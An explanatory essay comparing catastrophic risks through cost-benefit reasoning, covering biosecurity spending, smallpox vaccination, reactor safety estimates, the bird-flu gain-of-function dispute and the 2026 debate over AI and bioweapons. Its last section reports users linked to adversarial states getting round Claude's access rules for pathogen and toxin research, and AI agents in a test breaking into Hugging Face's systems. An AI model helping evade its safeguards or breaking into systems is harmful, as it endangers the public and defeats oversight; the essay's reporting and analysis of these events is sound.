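where C is the cost, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the share of the risk removed. A life-year is one year of one person's life, and they counted 50 for each death in the smaller classes. For extinction they counted about 10¹⁶, on the assumption that ten billion people would otherwise live at any one time for another 1.6 million years.

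| Threat | Events expected in a century | Cost per life-year saved | Cost if distant benefits count for little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, 1 to 10 deaths | 100 | $25 million to $250 million | not given |
| Event, 100 to 1,000 deaths | 10 | $2.5 million to $25 million | not given |
| Disaster, 10,000 to 100,000 deaths | 1 | $250,000 to $2.5 million | not given |
| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
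| Extinction, from pathogen research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Extinction, from the power law | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

They concluded that reducing the risk of extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing smaller attacks. That conclusion depends on counting people who have not been born. The last column discounts benefits by 5 percent for each year of delay, so a life-year a century from now counts for less than a hundredth of one today.

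With discounting, only the survey estimate gives a cost under $100,000 per life-year, which rich countries usually consider a reasonable price for health care. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that ordinary health care is the better purchase on the other two estimates. The case for spending to prevent extinction for the sake of people now alive therefore rests on the survey estimate, which they call subjective and unreliable.

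They write that preventing extinction is cost-effective for the near term if its chance is above 0.0001 a year. Their results suggest a much lower threshold, about 0.00015 to 0.00026 a century, so they may have meant "century" rather than "year".

More seriously, the table gives no cost for crises or global catastrophes, which include the epidemics that most forecasters worry about. The paper's formula can supply one. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people and has a yearly chance of 0.3 percent would happen an average of 0.3 times per century. Preventing 20 percent of the deaths would save 7.5 million life-years at about $33,000 each, well under the $100,000 threshold. If the yearly chance is 0.003 percent, the cost rises to $3.3 million per life-year, far above the threshold.

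The same $250 billion also reduces every risk in the table, so the risks don't need separate budgets. A better test would add up all the benefits, including the lower risk from natural pandemics, which the table leaves out. Comparing rows helps only when a government must choose between measures that work against different threats. For the worst threats, Millett and Snyder-Beattie favour cheap steps such as contingency plans and more staff for the biological weapons treaty's office, which had three people and cost less than $1 million a year. They also recommend more research into the risks before governments spend large sums based on such uncertain estimates.

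### Catastrophes in ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They think a policy based on the interests of future generations would demand extreme sacrifices that voters would refuse. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use, doesn't depend on those interests.

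They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 5 percent for nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics), they calculate a combined risk of about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent a decade. They then assess a package of measures against all three dangers:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
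2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package saves at least 181,500 expected American lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent reduces it to $646 billion, which is still more than the cost.

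About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the department's main value of $11.8 million, a lower discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. They defend it by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. This explains what the number means but gives no evidence for it. On their cautious assumptions, the package pays for itself only if the reduction is at least about 0.06 points.

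Measures against pandemics account for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, but engineered pandemics make up only about a sixth of the risk. On their own, those measures would have to remove about 15 percent of the danger from engineered pandemics. That share is smaller if, as they argue, the danger is greater than Ord's 3 percent, which covers only disasters from which humanity never recovers.

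Their argument is stronger in a footnote that doesn't rely on extinction or engineered diseases. A 2020 estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which implies a 1 percent chance each year. Cutting that chance by a fifth, to 0.8 percent, would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. The one-fifth reduction is an assumption, and if the measures cut the chance by only a tenth, these benefits would cover about half the cost. But both the frequency and the loss are based on real pandemics. The $16 trillion loss is also more than three times the largest in Mueller and Stewart's table.

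Shulman and Thornley add that measures can make each other less valuable. Suppose the chance of a dangerous outbreak is 10 percent, and the chance that it then becomes a catastrophe is also 10 percent, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer research halves the first chance, and early detection halves the second. Either measure alone cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other cuts it by only another 0.25. A measure that seems good value on its own may therefore not be once another is in place.

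### Smallpox vaccination, 2002–2003

The American government faced a choice of this kind in 2002. The United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and the World Health Organization had declared the disease eradicated in 1980. After the 2001 attacks, officials feared that Iraq or a terrorist group might hold secret stocks of the smallpox virus. The vaccine was effective, but it contained a live virus that occasionally killed people.

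Doctors could predict the number of vaccine deaths fairly well, as planners can with road deaths, but an attack might kill far more people or never happen.

In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (2003), Samuel Bozzette and colleagues compared deaths from smallpox releases with deaths from vaccination. They simulated releases ranging from a laboratory escape to a large national attack, and assumed that health officials would respond by isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts. They expected seven deaths from the smallest release, 300 from a medium-sized attack and about 55,000 from the largest. Vaccinating health workers in advance would kill about 25 people, and vaccinating the public as well would kill about 482.

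The break-even probability for each policy is the number of deaths the vaccine would cause divided by the number of lives the policy would save in an attack. Bozzette and colleagues found that vaccinating health workers would save lives overall if the chance of the medium-sized attack was above 22 percent, or if the chance of the largest was above 0.2 percent. Those thresholds imply that the policy would save about 114 lives in the medium-sized attack and 12,500 in the largest. Health workers benefit most because they meet infected patients first. The chance of an attack would have to be much higher to justify vaccinating everyone. Even if vaccinating everyone had prevented all 55,000 deaths, the threshold would have been about 0.9 percent.

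President George W. Bush announced the policy in December 2002, before the model appeared in print. He ordered vaccination for about half a million military personnel, asked health and emergency workers to volunteer, and did not recommend it for the public. This was close to the policy the model's results supported. Officials hoped for up to 500,000 civilian volunteers in the first phase and millions more later.

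The US smallpox programme had vaccinated about 39,000 health workers by October 2003. Many hospitals declined to take part, and at first there was no special compensation for people harmed by the vaccine. Doctors also found heart inflammation in some vaccinated people, which older records had not led them to expect. In March 2003, after two health workers died of heart attacks soon after vaccination, the CDC advised people with heart disease to stay out of the programme, although nobody could show that the vaccine had caused the deaths. That month the United States invaded Iraq, where searchers found no smallpox weapons.

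No attack came, but this doesn't prove that the policy was wrong. If the chance of a large attack had been 1 percent, vaccinating health workers would have been worthwhile on the model's figures, even though an attack would still have been unlikely. Unlike the government, each volunteer had to weigh a small personal risk against a benefit that would go mostly to patients and colleagues. Many evidently thought an attack too unlikely to justify that risk.

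### Measures that also work in quiet years

The smallpox programme would have helped only if someone had attacked, but other measures bring benefits even without an attack. Suppose the imaginary biosecurity programme also saves 20 lives a year by catching ordinary outbreaks sooner. To match the road programme, it then needs to save an average of only 30 more lives a year from attacks, so its break-even probability falls from 0.02 to 0.012 percent. If it saves 50 lives a year from ordinary disease, it matches the road programme even if nobody ever releases a pathogen.

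Disease surveillance is the clearest real example, because it detects an outbreak whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that quick detection, basic public health measures and the capacity to treat symptoms help regardless of a disease's origin. The World Bank estimated that bringing the world's health systems up to standard would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years. In 2014 only a third of countries reported meeting the standards.

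A rough calculation shows how much such a programme might achieve even if no bioterrorist attack occurs. Covid-19 killed more than 1.2 million Americans. If a pandemic of that size has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year and the programme prevents 20 percent of such pandemics, it would save about 2,400 American lives a year on average. If the United States paid the whole bill at the top of the World Bank's range, each life saved would cost about $1.4 million, less than a third of the cost per life in the road example. The result depends on the 20 percent figure, which comes from the World Bank and which nobody has tested.

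Not every biodefence measure has a second use. As Leitenberg complained, much of the money spent after 2001 brought no wider benefit to public health. A detector or drug for a single rare microbe is useful only against that microbe. This is one reason Millett and Snyder-Beattie prefer tests that can recognise many diseases and vaccine designs that scientists can adapt quickly. Sometimes a second use turns up later. In 2022, the United States used a newer smallpox vaccine, bought for its biodefence stockpile, against the spread of mpox, a related disease.

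General measures may still do little against the worst case, as the assumed 1 percent reduction in extinction risk suggests. A government worried mainly about a disease designed to defeat ordinary medicine would also need specialised measures, and could justify them only by the probability of an attack.

### The difficulty of proving that prevention worked

The hypothetical biosecurity programme lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3 to 0.27 percent. Over a century, the chance of seeing no such epidemic rises from about 74 to 76 percent. Statisticians would need more than 100,000 years of records to tell the two rates apart by counting epidemics. The 50 lives saved by the road programme would also be too few to distinguish from normal variation in a national toll of 36,640, but engineers can compare crashes on the rebuilt stretches before and after the work.

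This makes prevention hard to judge and easy to defend. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows's observation that a politician who supports more counterterrorism "can never be proven wrong". If no attack comes, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needs more of them. Biosecurity can face the opposite problem between pandemics, when money for preparation looks wasted because nothing has happened.

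In 2010 a National Research Council committee praised the Department of Homeland Security's analysis of natural hazards but found none of its methods adequate for decisions about terrorism. Mueller and Stewart describe a scoring system in which the department gave a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added them. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100 and receive protection, whereas multiplying the two numbers would have given it a score of zero.

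The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked the Department of Homeland Security for a cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. The department agreed that the study would be useful but said it would burden the agency's resources. Mueller and Stewart thought a few analysts could have done it within a year.

Agencies can test parts of a defence without waiting for a disaster. They can measure how many days a surveillance network takes to detect a new strain during an ordinary flu season, and use drills to time how long hospitals take to isolate patients. These tests help estimate r in the break-even formula, the share of the risk that a measure removes. They don't measure the chance of an attack.

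## How were such comparisons used over nuclear power and dangerous pathogen research?

In 1975 the US government published a study that compared the danger from nuclear reactors with that from car crashes, falls and hurricanes, and found reactors far safer. A little over three years later, the US nuclear regulator withdrew its support for the summary that made the comparison. In 2014 and 2015, scientists arguing over experiments that made bird flu more contagious also estimated the risk by multiplying the probability of a pandemic by its death toll. Their estimates of that probability differed by a factor of about 40 million.

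### Reactors, cars and meteors

About 60 people led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent three years and about $4 million on the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so the team could not estimate the risk by counting past deaths. Rasmussen's team wanted a realistic estimate, whereas earlier studies had deliberately assumed the worst consequences. They traced thousands of ways equipment and operators could fail, estimated the probability of each, and combined the results with data on weather and population.

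They estimated the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most melts to kill nobody. They then compared the risk from the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980 with the risk from ordinary accidents, mostly using figures for 1969.

| Cause of death, United States | Deaths a year | Annual fatality risk |
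|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 55,791 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 17,827 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air travel | 1,778 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 160 | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | estimated, not counted | 1 in 5 billion |

The reactor figure is for people living near a plant. About 15 million Americans lived within 25 miles of one, so the figure implies about 0.003 deaths a year.

Rasmussen's team also compared large accidents with other large accidents, which the bathtub slogan does not do. Air crashes that killed at least 100 people happened about every two years, and the team expected an earthquake to kill at least 1,000 about every 50 years. For 100 reactors, they put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people at 1 in a million a year, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many. They concluded that other accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than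 reactors to kill large numbers of people.

These figures include only deaths soon after an accident because, the team explained, nobody had comparable figures for the delayed deaths that other kinds of accident cause. But radiation can cause cancer decades later, so leaving out delayed deaths made a big difference. For an accident with a 1 in a million yearly chance per reactor, the summary gives 170 extra cancers a year, about 1 percent more than the exposed population would have anyway. If that lasted 30 years, the total would be about 5,000, while fewer than ten people would die soon after the accident. With 100 reactors, such accidents would add about 0.5 expected cancers a year, which is more than 100 times the figure for early deaths but still tiny beside the road toll.

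### The Lewis review

In 1977 the commission asked seven scientists with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review the study, after Congressman Morris Udall complained about it, especially its summary. The physicist Harold Lewis led the group.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called Rasmussen's study a conscientious and honest effort and its method sound. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that his team had understated the uncertainty. The team had said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. Lewis and colleagues thought the true range was much wider, though they couldn't say by how much.

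They found that the team had too little data on some failures, had used some wrong statistical methods, and had dealt poorly with failures in which a single event disables several safety systems meant to back each other up. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added almost nothing to the risk. Other errors made the estimate too high, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an emergency.

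One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with much confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience. Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, so by the rule of three the yearly chance could have been as high as 1.5 percent per reactor. That is 300 times the study's estimate, and the only support for the lower number was the model.

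Lewis and colleagues were harshest about the study's summary, its most widely read part. They said it did not convey the full consequences of an accident or the uncertainty in the probabilities, and that people had misused it in arguments about nuclear power. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed when asked whether the findings might be right but impossible to check. The electricity industry's research institute was more confident, arguing in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study could not have understated the risk by more than a factor of four and had most likely overstated it.

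On January 18, 1979, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its staff could still compare nuclear power with other risks, but had to state how uncertain the figures were. The commission also supported wider use of the method in its own decisions.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Fewer than 100 reactors had been running in the roughly three and a half years since the study came out, so its estimate implied less than a 2 percent chance of a melt over that period. Either the country had been unlucky or the estimate was too low. The accident caused no immediate deaths, as the study had predicted for most melts. It began with a small loss of cooling water, which operators made worse. Rasmussen's team had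 identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission was not giving these dangers enough attention.

The comparison with cars probably still holds. If the risk of early death near a reactor were 1,000 times higher than the study estimated, it would be 1 in 5 million, still far below the 1 in 4,000 risk from motor vehicles. But the comparison didn't settle the argument over nuclear power, because critics turned to the inputs, the error ranges and the harms it left out. It also couldn't do much to ease the dread that Slovic's surveys found, which had little to do with average death rates. The study's method outlasted the comparison, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses it, along with engineering judgement, throughout its regulation of reactors.

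### Bird flu in the laboratory

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The dispute over it grew out of work on H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Two laboratories, one run by the virologist Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the researchers wanted to identify warning signs that health officials could look for in wild viruses. A US advisory board asked them to delay publication, and in 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work that lasted more than eight months.

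In May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that even a moderate programme of such experiments would put many lives at risk, and that scientists should not run such risks if safer work could bring the same benefits. That October, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 18 of the more than 250 projects on these viruses funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

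The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who later co-wrote the paper on unpredictable deaths, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, published a fuller calculation two months after the pause began. It therefore defended the pause and could not have caused it. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, reasoned as follows:

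1. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories working with dangerous agents reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.
2. An infected worker would have a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting an outbreak that spread around the world. The chance of a pandemic is therefore 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory per year.
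3. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, then about 7 billion. If the new virus killed 1 to 60 percent of those infected, it would kill between about 17 million and 1.6 billion people.
4. Multiplying the chance by the toll gives between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year.

The paper gives the range in the third step as 2 million to 1.4 billion. The 2 million looks like a slip, because the inputs give 17 million, and 17 million is needed to reach the final figure of 2,000.

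If each laboratory caused an expected 2,000 deaths a year, 18 laboratories would cause about as many as American roads do now, though those deaths would be spread over the whole world.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. Many flu laboratories are safer than ordinary level 3 ones, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels, which makes the infection rate look too low. They also wanted the research compared with other uses of the money, such as developing better vaccines. Defenders had argued that the research could have unforeseen benefits, but so could other research.

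### Fouchier's answer

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier adjusted the same accident records for his own laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he counted fewer than one viral infection in 70,000 worker-years. His staff used airtight cabinets and worked in pairs when handling animals, and he assumed that these and other precautions made infection ten times less likely. He reduced the figure again by assuming that vaccination was 65 percent effective and antiviral drugs were 80 percent effective. For ten workers, the result was less than one infection in a million years.

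He then reduced the chance that an infection would spread by a factor of 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another factor of 100 for quarantine, and by a factor of 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory far less often than once in 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | How many times lower |
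|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infected worker, per laboratory per year | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 2,000 |
| Chance that the infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory per year | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million |

Fouchier also thought the death tolls were unrealistic, but this hardly matters, because even with 1.6 billion deaths his probabilities would give at most about 0.05 expected deaths a year. Nearly all of the gap comes from different estimates of how likely an infection is and how likely it is to spread. Four round numbers (the 10, the two 100s and the 2) together account for a factor of 200,000.

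In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 "arbitrary" and said no data supported the factor of 100 for quarantine. They estimated from clinical studies that drugs and vaccination together would make a worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine works only if someone notices the infection. They also thought Fouchier had counted some protection twice, because many workers in the original records were already vaccinated or treated.

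They applied the rule of three to his count of zero virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. That count is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.15 percent a year, close to the 0.2 percent he wanted to replace. The correct limit would be higher, because many of those laboratories did not work on viruses. Laboratory workers in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan had also caught infections by accident. In three recent incidents at the CDC, staff had sent out dangerous material that they wrongly thought was safe, and the sending laboratory's precautions do not protect people in the laboratory that receives it.

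Fouchier had once described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Another objection was that if ferret results are weak evidence of how the virus spreads between people, the experiments are safer but also less useful for predicting which wild viruses threaten humans.

Fouchier was right that an average for all laboratories is a poor guide to an unusually careful one, and some reduction in the estimated risk is reasonable. But his figure of once in 33 billion years holds only if all its assumptions do. Someone who is 99 percent sure that Fouchier is right, and assigns the remaining 1 percent probability to the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, should still expect about 20 deaths per laboratory per year, nearly all of them due to the chance that Fouchier is wrong.

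### Klotz adds up the laboratories

The arms control scientist Lynn Klotz accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument and asked what it meant for the whole field. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, used the formula

E = 1 − (1 − P)ʸⁿ

where P is one laboratory's yearly chance of an infection, y is the number of years, n is the number of laboratories, and E is the chance of at least one infection. With P at 1 in a million, 30 laboratories and ten years, E is 0.03 percent. Klotz assumed a 10 percent chance that an infection would start a pandemic and a toll of 140 million:

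0.0003 × 0.1 × 140 million = 4,200 expected deaths

That is 14 deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz pointed out that no ethics board would approve a study that might kill 14 human subjects a year. At the ordinary infection rate of 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one infection over the decade would be 45 percent.

The calculation uses Fouchier's infection rate but not his lower estimate of the chance of spread. With his highest figure for that chance, 0.003 percent, the result falls from 14 deaths to about 0.004.

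In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier made this objection and complained that "apocalyptic scenarios" had damaged the debate. He said only a handful of laboratories did such work, which lowers the total but not the 14 per laboratory. He agreed with Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines did not exist for some of the viruses, and that no biosafety measure could stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory. The anthrax letters are the obvious precedent for deliberate removal.

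Records of laboratory infections could not show which side was right. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013) noted in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* that none of the 11 laboratory infections reported from 2004 to 2010 spread to anyone else. But none of them involved a virus, so they reveal little about flu.

### Gryphon and the 2017 policy

Lipsitch and Inglesby had called for an independent assessment, and the NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to do one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that Gryphon put the chance of an accident in such American research starting a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. Gryphon expected escaped natural flu strains to kill between 4 million and 80 million people. If a modified strain killed as many, expected deaths would be between 80 and 80,000 a year worldwide, or roughly 3 to 3,200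 in the United States if Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population.

Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, which doubles those totals. This part of the estimate is weaker because there are records of accidents but very few of theft.

In *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), Klotz reworked Gryphon's figures for one kind of bird flu escaping through an infected worker. Klotz estimated a chance of about 1 in 55,000 that ten laboratories working for ten years would start a pandemic. Per laboratory per year, that is about 1/560 of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate and about 6,000 times Fouchier's highest.

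Fouchier had compared the risk from his research with that of natural flu pandemics, which have occurred roughly every 30 years, or a 3.3 percent chance each year. The comparison is fair but limited, and it has the same weakness as the one with bathtubs. Officials deciding whether to fund the research need to know how much risk it adds and whether it prevents more harm than it adds. If pandemics caused by the research were as deadly as natural ones, it would have to prevent about 3 percent of natural pandemics to offset the risk it adds at the top of Gryphon's range, and 0.06 percent at the bottom. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no evidence that the research had improved any decision by health officials.

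Gryphon's assessment was commissioned because of the 2014 pause, and it informed the advice that shaped the next policy. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board, which had Gryphon's results, concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and that December the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a review process and lifted the pause. Reviewers had to judge, case by case, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work as well. The policy set no maximum number of expected deaths and did not require the quantitative assessment of each experiment that Lipsitch and Inglesby had wanted.

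The numbers helped narrow the range of concerns but then played little part in the decisions. Gryphon's own staff thought the evidence behind such numbers was thin. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) called for more research on how laboratory accidents happen.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, relied instead on a worst case. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and told agencies to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order justified this by listing what such research could lead to, including widespread deaths, a weakened public health system and damage to national security, without saying how likely any of these were.

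The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on July 28, bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways, and for certain research abroad. The stated reason is that the benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks, and that such work "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". This uses the language of expected harm, but the ban applies however low the probability of harm, so it treats a laboratory with Fouchier's precautions the same as one without them.

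According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the policy replaces rules based on a list of pathogens with an approach based on the potential consequences of the research. That is closer to what Kaplan and Garrick called a hazard than to what they called a risk. Other research that might make an agent more harmful can still go ahead after independent review, according to the NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Estimates of probability could matter in that review.

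A flat ban can be sensible when estimates differ by a factor of millions. It is simple to apply, and nobody has to trust a laboratory's account of its own safety. But it gives up whatever the banned experiments would have taught. Some infectious disease and biosafety experts said in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions, which were due to take effect in mid-November, could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

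How large that loss would have to be depends on inputs that scientists were disputing in 2015. If an American government counts only American deaths, at 4 percent of the world total and $14.2 million each, then on the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, a year of this work in one laboratory would have to be worth more than $1.1 billion to justify the risk. On Klotz's estimate, it would have to be worth about $8 million, and on Fouchier's, using Klotz's death toll, no more than about $2,400. A critic who thinks the ban costs too much needs either inputs close to Fouchier's or evidence of very large benefits.

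## How is the comparison used in the debate over regulating AI?

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed that scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Bill Gates warned of a billion deaths. Several biologists replied that the danger was exaggerated. As in the comparison of terrorism with bathtub accidents, those warning of the danger pointed to what could happen, while their critics pointed to what has happened so far.

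### Five cases and a letter

The five cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Amodei links to, and only three of them concern viruses. Many readers thought Amodei's letter itself described the cases. The medical historian Honigsbaum (2026) writes in *Regulate or die!* that it did, and that researchers had used Claude to modify viruses in all five.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did |
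|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry | A filter blocked a request for help with a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Bird flu in mammals | Older, weaker models helped with planning, data analysis and writing |
| Relatives of the smallpox virus | Drafted a grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software to alter them, mainly in search of painkillers |
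| Other toxins | Helped redesign toxins on a computer and write progress reports |

The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. It described the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of sensitive research by state institutions that had got around its access rules. It found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, and most were ordinary civilian science. The news article *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported this as an admission that "threat actors" had used the models "to try to develop bioweapons".

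None of the five cases involved a terrorist. If the research did serve a weapons programme, it would be a state's programme, which falls outside both bioterrorism as defined here and Righetti's estimate for lone attackers. The cases are evidence that skilled scientists find AI useful, but they provide very little evidence about how many unskilled people would attempt an attack.

In his letter *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two main reasons for slowing down, and neither is bioterrorism. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI. The second is that in July, during a test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He mentions bioterrorism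 together with cyberattacks in a list of AI's risks, but gives no probability or death toll for it.

Gates gave death tolls but no probabilities. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gates also told the *New York Times* journalist Ezra Klein that AI can already empower a bioterrorist to kill "hundreds of millions", a claim about what is possible.

Even a fairly small probability of a billion deaths is comparable with the toll from accidents. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and an event that killed a billion would match that on average if it had a 0.12 percent chance of happening each year, or about 1 in 800. Righetti's estimate of 0.15 percent looks similar, but most of the epidemics it covers would be far smaller. On a log-normal curve with his range of death tolls, fewer than one in a million would kill a billion people. On the power law that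 Cirillo and Taleb fitted to natural epidemics, about one in 60 of those that killed a million would kill a billion. Gates's warning therefore depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's tail, which nobody can check.

One AI researcher that month put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2030 at more than 10 percent, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). Spread over four years, a 10 percent chance of extinction means 8.5 million expected American deaths a year, about 230 times the road toll. Even if the chance were one-hundredth as large, expected deaths would still exceed road deaths. But the estimate covers every way AI might kill everyone and includes no separate figure for disease.

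In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating the danger as a fixed number. He rejects the image of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is right that a single number hides this, which is a reason to give two, as Williams and colleagues did when they asked experts for the chance of a major epidemic with and without safeguards. Regulators need to know the difference between those two estimates.

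### The critics

Honigsbaum quotes Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, who wrote that many of the examples were "just basic research" with "scary-sounding names" and told *Science* he worried about companies deciding which research is dangerous and shutting it down. Andersen's objection is strong against the headlines but weaker against Anthropic's own account, in which the company says the same work could lead to vaccines. The objection also does not address whether AI could help someone who is not a virologist.

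Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* that AI's net impact on biosecurity risk "right now" was "modest". Unlike Gates, he was describing the current size of the risk. Both could be right, because a small increase in probability is compatible with an enormous worst case.

Other sceptics stressed that designing a virus is not the same as producing one that causes disease. IT之家's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider article, quotes the Google engineer Anselm Levskaya, who has worked on engineered viruses. He pointed out that someone with a computer-generated sequence still has to make the virus in a laboratory and find out whether it spreads and causes disease. The computer scientist Eric Xing said that people who equate a blueprint with a virus are either lying for attention or ignorant.

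This is a good argument against assuming that AI design tools would lead directly to a billion deaths. But the laboratory steps make an attack harder without ruling it out, and AI can give advice about that work too. Experiments are needed to measure how much that advice helps.

Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who studies coronaviruses, accused AI companies of wanting people to worry about "imaginary bioweapons" so that nobody examines the safety of the companies' own products. The timing invited suspicion. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that a researcher had just resigned over what he saw as irresponsible AI development. This motive doesn't settle whether the warning is right, though, because a company can gain from a true warning as well as a false one.

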